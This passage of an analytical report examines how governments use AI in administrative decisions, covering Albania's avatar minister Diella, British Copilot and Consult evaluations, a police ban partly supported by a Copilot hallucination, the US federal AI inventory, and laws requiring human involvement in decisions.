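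A common cause explains the resemblance at least as well. The White House had been urging every agency to adopt AI since April 2025. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) treats both plans as attempts to do more with a shrinking workforce. The transport department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Comment sorting can't have started with DOGE, because agencies had used AI to categorise comments for years before DOGE existed.

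The case is mainly relevant to the scope and reinforcement tests. The use of AI spread from choosing rules to delete to drafting new ones, but there is no evidence that the first use caused the second. HUD hasn't disclosed whether it has dropped SweetREX. If it has, that would also count against a ratchet on the reversal test.

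## Does Albania's AI minister decide anything?

Albania's government named a chatbot called Diella minister for public procurement in September 2025. There is no public evidence that Diella decided, scored or screened any tender in the next fourteen months. The government plans to use it in almost every stage of public purchasing once a new electronic system is ready, probably in autumn 2027.

### From help desk to cabinet

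Diella began in January 2025 as a help assistant on e-Albania, the online portal for hundreds of Albanian public services. The state's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Diella helped people navigate the site and obtain documents, which involves little or no judgement about anyone's case.

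On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented his new cabinet to his Socialist Party, with Diella in charge of procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes Diella's main task as assessing every bid independently. Rama promised "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". He also said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

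A week later the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, gave a three-minute speech to parliament from two large screens. "I am not here to replace people but to help them," it said. Somebody else had presumably written the script. Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, but it passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. They believed that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but didn't explain how (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

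The minister's face and voice belonged to Anila Bisha, an actor. According to her court filing, she had signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a chatbot on the portal, and she says nobody told her about the cabinet post. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that she sued for €1 million. The government rejects her claim. Her complaint depends on the difference between a digital assistant and a minister, which also mattered in a Constitutional Court case.

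### A title without powers

Two presidential decrees, dated 12 and 15 September 2025, appointed Rama and then his cabinet. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, quotes a decree that makes Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry called Diella. (He dates it to 19 September.)

Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the court to strike out the passages about the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and had given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026.

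Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the decision, in which the court considered three grounds for taking the case and rejected each. It can review general rules, but it found that these passages affected only Rama and created no new powers or structures. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the lawmakers weren't a party to any such dispute. It can also rule on whether an official is eligible for office, but it found no official whose eligibility it could examine.

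The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it called Diella an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. Diella also doesn't have the organisation, assets or legal responsibility of a ministry. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional.

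The opposition therefore lost largely because Diella lacked the powers its title implied. The court also held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. Public bodies kept their existing procurement powers, and a contract Diella awarded on its own would presumably have no legal basis.

An AI system can have an official title without any delegated power, or the reverse. Diella had a seat in the cabinet, but no buyer is known to have acted on its answers. DOGE acted on ChatGPT's answers at the National Endowment for the Humanities, although ChatGPT had no official role there.

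The ruling concerns only formal authority. Under it, an official can still approve whatever the software recommends, so it doesn't determine how much real authority Diella will have once the new system runs.

### Fourteen months without a known tender

The court described Diella as an instrument for processing data in procurement and tendering. This legal description doesn't show that anyone had used it on a tender. In February 2026, Shehu found that it was still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) still describes its work on tenders as in the future and says the government had not fully explained how it would do that work.

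By contrast, Charter97, a Belarusian news site, reports that a December analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Charter97's report doesn't name a tender or a task. It is also hard to reconcile with Rama's speech the following November, when he said the government was ready to start building the new system.

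Officials may have tried Diella on procurement files without announcing it. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), a legal analysis, recommends a public register of every AI system that Albanian state bodies use, with its purpose, oversight and audit results. Such a register would show whether officials have used Diella this way.

### The plan of November 2026

The government presented its new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026, according to Kalemi (2026) in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The avatar introduced the model in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. A state body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, will run purchases for ministries and other public bodies. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Rama* that procurement will have its own administration and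 that the government is urging local authorities to join.

In a speech published in the government Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama gives Diella two rather different jobs. One is to assemble a virtual file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. This mostly involves looking up answers that are either right or wrong, and it could save honest bidders a lot of trouble.

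The other job requires judgement. Rama said that Diella would supervise technical specifications, price ceilings, and the examination and evaluation of bids, and that it was being prepared to offer solutions at every stage. AI would also help analyse risks and draft the tender documents, so the same system might check its own drafts.

According to the press office's summary, technology will support each stage, but humans will still make the decisions. This is a clear retreat from 2025, when the government advertised independent assessment of every bid. Of the five degrees of delegation, the plan now seems to fit drafting and recommending.

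But the person who makes the final decision may have little left to decide. Suppose a hospital needs 200 beds, and three firms could supply them for €180,000, €190,000 and €210,000. If the software sets a price ceiling of €185,000, only the first firm can bid. If it sets the ceiling at €220,000 but requires a feature that only the third firm offers, the hospital will pay €30,000 more than it needed to. In both cases, even an honest evaluation committee would receive one valid bid and approve it. Whether officials really make the decision therefore depends on how closely they examine the specification and the ceiling before the tender opens.

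Reports seem to conflict on when Albania will start using AI in procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported on 7 October 2026 that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had announced a start "within the autumn". The text of Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives her aim as autumn of the following year, 2027. The later date, which is a target rather than a commitment, is almost certainly right, because by mid-November 2026 the government was only ready to start building the system.

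Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, which will join Diella in the new procurement system, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. The court's reasoning would apply to Gjoni too, so it adds no legal power. Gjoni could provide a useful check if it reviewed Diella's work independently, but if both ran on the same model, they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

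### The agency that built it

AKSHI, which built and controls Diella, answers to the prime minister. It also buys much of the state's digital infrastructure, and since December 2025 it has been at the centre of a corruption case.

That month, a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials at the request of SPAK, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had also charged two technology company owners. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. No court had found anyone guilty, and IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists,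 reports that nobody had yet been indicted.

Prosecutors accuse two businessmen of leading a group that manipulated AKSHI's tenders, partly through violence and hostage-taking, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. Both men initially escaped arrest, but Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that one was in custody by late August. The OCCRP reports that prosecutors accuse AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

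Tirana Times reports that AKSHI paid about 2.1 billion lekë (more than €20 million) to companies linked to one of the businessmen, according to public spending data. The payments don't prove that anyone rigged the contracts. The development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and when reporters asked Rama about the case, he said "we have to wait and see", according to the Kosovan newspaper Koha.

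If the allegations are true, they weaken the promise of incorruptible tenders, because software that scores bids can't detect a threat that persuades a rival to withdraw an appeal. It might flag that the same firms keep winning, but somebody would then have to investigate, as human prosecutors did in this case.

The case also makes it more important to know who can alter the software. Kayser-Bril argues that officials and bidders take a risk when they collude, and that a system nobody can audit would remove much of that risk. Someone could change the code or plant misleading examples in the training data to make favoured firms win, and there would be no trace of the tampering. He offers no evidence that anyone has done this to Diella.

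A well-kept system could also make corruption easier to prove. If the state stored every bid with the model version and instructions used to assess it, an auditor could rerun a hundred old tenders and look for odd results, which is impossible with a committee's memory of a meeting. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but the audits would be much more credible if someone outside AKSHI and the prime minister's office could do them.

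### What the procurement figures show

Rama argues that the new model continues a reform that was already working. The share of procurement procedures that involved direct negotiation without a prior notice fell from 31 per cent in 2012, the year before his party took office, to 2.4 per cent in the past year. In 2025, 23 per cent of contracts in Albania had only one bidder, against 32.3 per cent in the European Union. Albania also scored 81 out of 100 for procurement, the highest score in the region, in an assessment by SIGMA, a programme of the EU and the OECD that reviews public administration.

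He compared procurement scandals to a failed hospital operation, which makes the news while 60,000 successful ones a year do not. The comparison is partly fair, because a few rigged tenders, even large ones, don't show that most are rigged. The fall from 31 to 2.4 per cent is also substantial.

The figures have limits even as evidence about corruption. Rama's percentages are shares of procedures, not of spending. If a country ran 1,000 procedures, and the 24 without competition were each twenty times as large as the others, those 24 would account for a third of all spending. A tender can also attract three bids from firms that have agreed in advance who will win. Small and medium-sized firms win 93 per cent of Albanian contracts, compared with 46 per cent in the EU, but Rama conceded that the EU's economy has a different structure.

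Rama's figures provide no evidence about AI. Most of the period they cover came before Diella existed, and it is not known to have taken part in any tender since. If the improvement is real, it came from changes in law and administration and from earlier software, such as the electronic procurement system that Albania introduced in the mid-2000s.

It will also be hard to measure the effect of AI after 2027, because the government is centralising purchases at the same time. If the share of tenders with only one bid drops to 15 per cent, the cause may be specialist buyers rather than AI. Comparing local authorities that join with those that stay out would help a little, although those that volunteer may already be better run. The Centralised Purchasing Operator could test the effect more reliably by using Diella on a random half of its tenders.

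### Publicity, and what might follow it

Up to November 2026, publicity is a better explanation for Diella's cabinet post than the delegation of decisions. Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai in February 2026, from more than 1,500 entries, although it was still a chatbot. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that some governments in the Western Balkans worry that political avatars could become scapegoats. Romania's government set a precedent in 2023 when it introduced an "AI councillor" called Ion. Ion's public demonstration turned out to be staged, and its website no longer worked by early 2025.

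The procurement plan looks more serious than Ion did. The government has included the central buyer in discussions of next year's budget, approved a bill to amend the procurement law, and signed an agreement for six months of technical help from UNOPS, the United Nations' project and procurement office. Albania wants to join the EU by 2030, which gives it a strong reason to improve procurement. None of this work required an avatar, but a project can be real and still have a publicity campaign. If the system starts on time, it will begin operating two years after the minister's appointment.

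A working system could move power away from the ministries. According to Verfassungsblog, the prime minister's office and AKSHI supervise the AI directly, no parliamentary committee is responsible for it, and it could strengthen Rama's hold on the state. Much of this shift would come from central purchasing, which many countries use without AI. But the software could also let someone who controls Diella's instructions slant the tender specifications for every ministry at once, while a corrupt official in one ministry can slant only that ministry's.

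How much power the ministries lose will depend on details such as who may change Diella's instructions and what a ministry must do to reject a specification that Diella has drafted. If rejecting a draft takes much more work than accepting it, as it did for HUD staff who wanted to keep a rule that SweetREX had proposed cutting, the ministries will keep their legal powers but seldom use them.

Albania is relevant mainly to the scope test. It doesn't confirm a ratchet, because the move from answering citizens' questions to assessing bids is still only planned. On the capacity test, it is slight evidence against a ratchet, since the government is building up a specialised procurement staff before the software arrives.

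## Do civil-service AI tools shift decisions or only speed up paperwork?

Most officials who use AI use it to summarise meetings, draft emails and look things up, not to cancel grants or repeal rules. Several British government evaluations of such tools measure how much time the tools save and how closely their output matches the work of human readers, but not whether officials decide differently when they use them. In at least one case, British police used false information from an AI search to support a ban on visiting football supporters in Birmingham.

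### Twenty-six minutes a day

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a language model inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, where it can search any file or email its user is allowed to open. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports 1,424 uses that staff recorded in diaries, each covering one week in late 2024. About 30 per cent were summaries of meetings, messages or research, and another 20 per cent were drafts of emails, reports and briefings.

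Nearly all of this is drafting, the lowest of the five degrees of delegation, but some is closer to a decision. Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* mentions that staff at Companies House, which keeps the register of British companies, used Copilot to draft replies to customers and update public records.

The largest trial ran in the last three months of 2024 and gave Copilot to 20,000 employees of twelve government organisations. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The average comes from a survey of 7,115 users, who each picked a range for the time they thought they had saved. The analysts used the midpoint of each range, and nobody timed the work itself. Seventeen per cent noticed no clear saving, but 82 per cent said they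 wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot.

In a statement published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister said the trial had a "robust methodology". That overstated its rigour, because the trial had no comparison group and only about a third of the licence holders answered the survey.

The business department's evaluation was stricter because it also counted wasted time. If an official spent 30 minutes with Copilot on a task that would otherwise have taken 50, the department counted 20 minutes saved, but if she discarded the result or did the task only because she had Copilot, it counted 30 minutes lost. The department still found small savings on most tasks, especially writing, but no evidence that these made anyone more productive. Slides took seven minutes less to produce but needed corrections, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no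 clear productivity boost*.

The department's finding on productivity is weak evidence in either direction. Only about 300 people took part in the diary study, and the reports of no improvement came from a handful of interviewed colleagues.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without a licence, and adjusted for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group and adjustments may explain why this is lower than the earlier trial's 26 minutes, although the two trials also covered different staff. The estimate still relies on self-reports, and the licences went to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues.

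Jobcentre staff and other frontline workers had no access to Copilot in that trial, so it provides little evidence about decisions on individual benefit claims. Their exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Computing's report that the department's staff used Copilot to tailor advice for jobseekers, unless head office staff wrote the advice. In April 2025, nine months before it published the evaluation, the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot with fewer features.

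None of these figures measures whether Copilot changed a decision. An official could save as much time on a briefing that omits the best objection to a policy as on a complete one. But policy teams in the cross-government trial found that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that contained conflicting opinions, which are common in policy work. The business department found that staff checked Copilot's output inconsistently, and some reported hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact.

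The trials are also old. They tested software from 2024 and early 2025, and the models behind such assistants have improved greatly since.

### Sorting 70,000 replies

The government has tested another tool, Consult, much more directly against human judgement. Consult sorts the public's responses to consultations on proposed policies. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. An official web page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, estimates that analysing the responses costs £20 million a year and reports that, in early tests, Consult did the analysis for a four-hundredth of the usual cost.

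Consult first lists common themes in all the answers to a question. The policy team edits the list. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and a dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them read the original answers.

According to the government's public record of DSIT's *Consult*, the tool makes no policy decisions but is expected to show analysts which responses to explore further. If analysts read only those responses, Consult is screening the public's replies.

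Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and found it generally good at matching responses to themes. Reviewers left its choices unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. A much larger test followed on a consultation about reforms to health and disability benefits, with 125 people carrying out the review, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator is the government team that built Consult, so it was evaluating its own tool.

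The evaluation scored agreement with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A. Consult found half of the reviewer's themes (0.5), and everything it found was right (1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.67

In the main phase, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 responses. Consult's average score was 0.816, and reviewers left 73 per cent of its answers unchanged. In an earlier phase, two people reviewed each of 17,000 responses. They agreed completely on 65 per cent, with an average score of 0.710. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

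That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers saw the themes Consult had already ticked and changed any they thought were wrong. A reviewer who changed nothing would have given Consult a perfect score.

Starting from Consult's answers also makes two reviewers look less consistent with each other than with Consult. Suppose each independently changes 27 per cent of the answers. Each agrees with Consult 73 per cent of the time, but both leave the same answer alone only 53 per cent of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make identical changes, they will agree with Consult more than with each other, even if someone working from scratch would have chosen quite different themes. A fairer test would compare Consult with people who hadn't seen its answers.

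The scores were also unstable for replies submitted through a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Changes to the list of themes might explain some of this jump, but reviewers might also have become more willing to accept what they saw.

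There is better evidence that reviewers were reading the responses. Most responses were short, so the median check time of 19 seconds does not necessarily mean reviewers were rubber-stamping them. Responses checked in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which most people can read in less than ten seconds. Even when reviewers finished in under five seconds, they made an average of 0.4 changes per response. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a similar median of 23 seconds in the Scottish test.

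Reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them only 6,498 times, so in their view Consult missed themes much more often than it assigned wrong ones. These changes hardly affected how the themes ranked. The average theme moved half a place, and only four of 140 moved more than two places.

However, the ranking test left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, it would leave out a point made by 2,000 people. Because a consultation isn't a vote, a single reply that spots a legal flaw can be more useful than 10,000 that repeat a common complaint.

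The choice of themes may matter even more than how responses are sorted into them. Suppose 400 people warn that a reform would cut off claimants whose illness varies from week to week, and Consult puts their responses under "concerns about assessments" with 9,000 others. Every label would be correct, but the minister's chart wouldn't show the warning. Reviewers could tick "none of the above" when a response fitted no theme, and did so for 4.5 per cent of responses. That is a reasonable check for missing themes, but it can't detect a theme that is too broad.

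Human analysts also group responses too broadly, and the policy team can split a theme before Consult starts sorting. But under the old method, someone read every response and could mention a striking one to a colleague. After the tests, the department decided to use Consult on the full benefits consultation. US agencies that sort public comments with AI face the same problem.

### How a summary can move a decision

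A minister who reads a two-page summary of a 40-page file will mostly decide based on the points in the summary, so whoever writes the summary has some authority over the decision. Private secretaries and junior officials have always had this influence, but they differ in what they notice and leave out. If thousands of officials use the same model, its omissions may recur across government.

Experiments on the public suggest that AI summaries can shift people's views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people saw search results on four debated topics, with or without an AI summary that favoured one side. Those who saw a summary moved towards the side it favoured, both in their attitudes and in the policies they supported. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no such difference to policy support.

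*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an AI system brought the decisions of people with different leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Chatbots that flatter their users would be expected to push people further in the direction they already lean. Each of the 1,500 participants completed ten out of thirty tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. If officials' fines had a standard deviation of £1,000, an effect of that size would bring the average fines of a strict group and a lenient group £220 closer together.

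This could be an improvement for fines, because similar offenders would get similar penalties. It would be less welcome in policy advice, where a minister may need to hear that the experts disagree.

Officials might be harder to influence than the participants in these experiments, because they know their subject and have a duty to check, or easier, because they have many other files to get through. A department could test this cheaply by giving 200 officials the same file, with an AI summary for half of them, and comparing their decisions. The business department observed eleven people doing set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, but it assessed quality, accuracy and speed.

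### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters in the stadium. Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety conditions for sports grounds, had banned them three weeks earlier. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before.

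The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, later reviewed the evidence. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies in a report that the police gave the group on 24 October. One was the claim that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham in November 2023. That match never took place. Someone involved told Cooke that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

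The invented match can't have caused the ban, because the group had already decided on it on 16 October. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), says the later report underpinned the ban, but the report at most helped keep it in place.

However, an earlier letter also contained material from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). On 9 October, the chair of the advisory group told the police that there had been "challenge" to excluding away supporters and asked for a clearer rationale. The police replied the next day with several questionable claims about Amsterdam, including that "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told Cooke that one person had been thrown into a canal, and that he was a Maccabi supporter. The committee does not say which claims came from Copilot.

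The police would probably have recommended the ban without Copilot. They already preferred to exclude away supporters when the chair asked for reasons, and their spoken briefing on 16 October didn't repeat the letter's errors. At least one error didn't come from AI. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that a figure for the number of Dutch officers was a "professional assumption". Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

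Copilot's role therefore resembles ChatGPT's at the National Endowment for the Humanities, where it supplied reasons for cuts that people already wanted to make. But in Birmingham the reasons were a response to a direct challenge. An accurate letter would have given the sceptics more grounds for objecting, and Cooke notes that the false claims would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided on their recommendation.

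Several people could have caught the invented match. A staff member passed it to the commander who wrote the report, which then went to the force's most senior level and the advisory group. Nobody looked up the fixture, which would have taken a minute. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, whose job includes checking such claims.

No one had formally delegated anything to Copilot. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford didn't know about it at first. Guildford told MPs in December and again in January that the error hadn't come from AI, then corrected himself in a letter on 12 January 2026. In August 2026, the IOPC announced an investigation into the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out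 of briefings.

Most organisations in the cross-government trial had turned off Copilot's internet access, which would have blocked a search like this one. But that setting works only if staff use only the authorised version. Unauthorised use also won't appear in any official register of AI systems, and this case emerged only after two parliamentary hearings and an inspection.

### What the US inventory counts

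US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, apart from those in defence and intelligence. The 2025 edition came out in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the rise in federal AI use cases at 105 per cent, from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent. The percentages differ because the 2024 totals differ. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a 2024 total of about 2,133, which matches the smaller rise. The 1,757 figure is probably an earlier, incomplete tally.

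Even 69 per cent overstates the growth in use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that it had mainly changed what it reported (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the rise is about 51 per cent.

Agencies had retired about 325 of the listed uses, or roughly 9 per cent. This is useful evidence of quiet cancellations, but a two-month trial of meeting transcripts counts the same in the inventory as a system that screened benefit claims for years. The total also doesn't show whether people took the work back or the agency bought newer software.

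The number of uses that agencies rate as risky rose from 351 to 445, but their share of all uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 per cent. The test for rating a use as risky changed between the two counts. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Under President Trump, they flag a use as "high-impact" only if AI is the "principal basis" for such an outcome.

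Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their risk label, including a tool that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of these, the agency said AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also listed 110 uses that would normally count as high-impact but that they had decided were not. In April 2026, agencies had to make high-impact uses meet minimum safety practices or stop them. Several agencies edited their inventories around that time, and some removed risk labels.

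The new test doesn't cover most of the influence that summaries and drafts can have. An official can nearly always say that her own judgement was the principal basis for a decision, even if everything she knew about the case came from a summary. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would cover the Copilot search in Birmingham, but also almost any decision by an official who uses a chatbot, so agencies would need a way to pick out the serious cases.

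Ordinary chatbots are also hard to find in the inventory. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial tools together instead of listing each use, unless a use is high-impact. Yet more than three-quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to a budget official quoted by FedScoop. The inventory also doesn't cover DOGE's uses of AI. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required risk-management information for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation.

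Some entries describe tools that do more than paperwork. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the health department, lists two that look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders on diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE did similar screening at the humanities endowment, but ACF may have had the idea independently, since it was under the same orders.

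The British and American tools are relevant mainly to the scope and reversal tests. Access grew quickly in both countries, but apart from Consult's move from trials to a full consultation, there is little evidence that drafting tools were used for more of the judging. The roughly 325 American retirements are slight evidence against a ratchet, because they suggest that agencies can often stop using AI without much resistance.

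## Does the law keep a human in the decision, and does that human still decide?

Most legal systems still require a person to take part in important administrative decisions, or let people ask for a human review afterwards. Since 2024, the US federal government and Britain have loosened their rules, while the EU and Australia have added some. But a law can require an official's name on a decision without ensuring that she has read the file and formed a view. Two American programs are test cases for how much that matters. Nevada uses AI to draft its rulings on unemployment benefits, and Medicare pays companies to use AI to review requests for treatment.

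### What the law asks of the person who decides

When a statute gives an official a choice, she must actually make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, an English case from 1970, the housing minister refused to let a company dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court set the refusal aside because, although the housing minister had signed it, he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An official who accepts whatever a program recommends risks breaking the same rule. She may use its recommendations, as ministers use advice from civil servants, so long as she is willing to depart from them.

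Legislatures can relax this rule. Australian social security law lets computer programs make decisions and treats those decisions as the responsible official's own. Where no such law applies, requiring a human to decide can have odd results. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel interest on his tax debt. A majority of the court held that the tax office had made no decision to cancel the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so he still owed it.

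Officials must often give reasons too, although the duty varies between countries. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains that American agencies have to give their true reasons and can't invent plausible ones afterwards. Courts can check this even when a decision is too technical for them to judge the result. AI drafting makes the check harder. If a model writes the explanation and an official signs it after a quick look, the reasons may be sound, but they aren't the ones she based her decision on.

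The right to be heard depends on what is at stake. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed a person's interest in a benefit, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards against the government's interest in saving effort. It allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a full hearing, as long as it held one afterwards. For unemployment benefits, federal law goes further and requires states to offer claimants who are refused a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal.

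Courts enforce these rules unevenly because they usually see only the signed decision and the official record. Since the 1940s, the Supreme Court has discouraged litigants from questioning officials about how they reached their decisions. The judge in the humanities grants case learned about ChatGPT's role only because the government had to hand over its files and its employees had to testify.

### Two looser, two tighter

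*The United States* has loosened its federal rules. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, still requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and an appeal "when appropriate". But the memorandum drops the 2024 version's requirements to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out where practicable. It applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't bind Nevada, and a refused applicant can't easily enforce it in court.

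*The European Union* has tightened its rules but delayed some of them. Since 2018, its data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a contract, a law or their explicit consent allows it. One way around this is to have a person sign off on each decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround by ruling that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, it ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach such a decision.

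The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and requires that the people overseeing them can override them and stay aware of the risk of over-relying on them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed in May 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030, so an agency can postpone the duties for years by installing its software early.

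Britain has loosened its law more openly. It inherited the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with a general permission. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so the change probably matters less for disability benefits than for business licences. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The regulator and the courts will presumably have to decide how much checking is meaningful.

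In *Australia*, from 10 December 2026, government agencies and larger businesses must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The rule doesn't require a person to make those decisions. The 2023 inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme, recommended a broader framework for automated decisions in government, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024.

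Any such framework will have to work in busy offices. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If people can write a long appeal in two minutes with a language model, officials will have more to read and a stronger reason to use software to read it.

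### A hundred files a day

Doubts about human oversight predate the current language models. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without making them safer. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that their proposed oversight would work.

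Suppose an official must approve 100 AI-drafted rulings in a seven-hour day. She has just over four minutes for each. A two-page draft takes her about two and a half minutes to read, which leaves less than two minutes to compare it with the claimant's documents. She would notice a missing paragraph, but probably not that the draft had overlooked a doctor's letter on page 31 of those documents.

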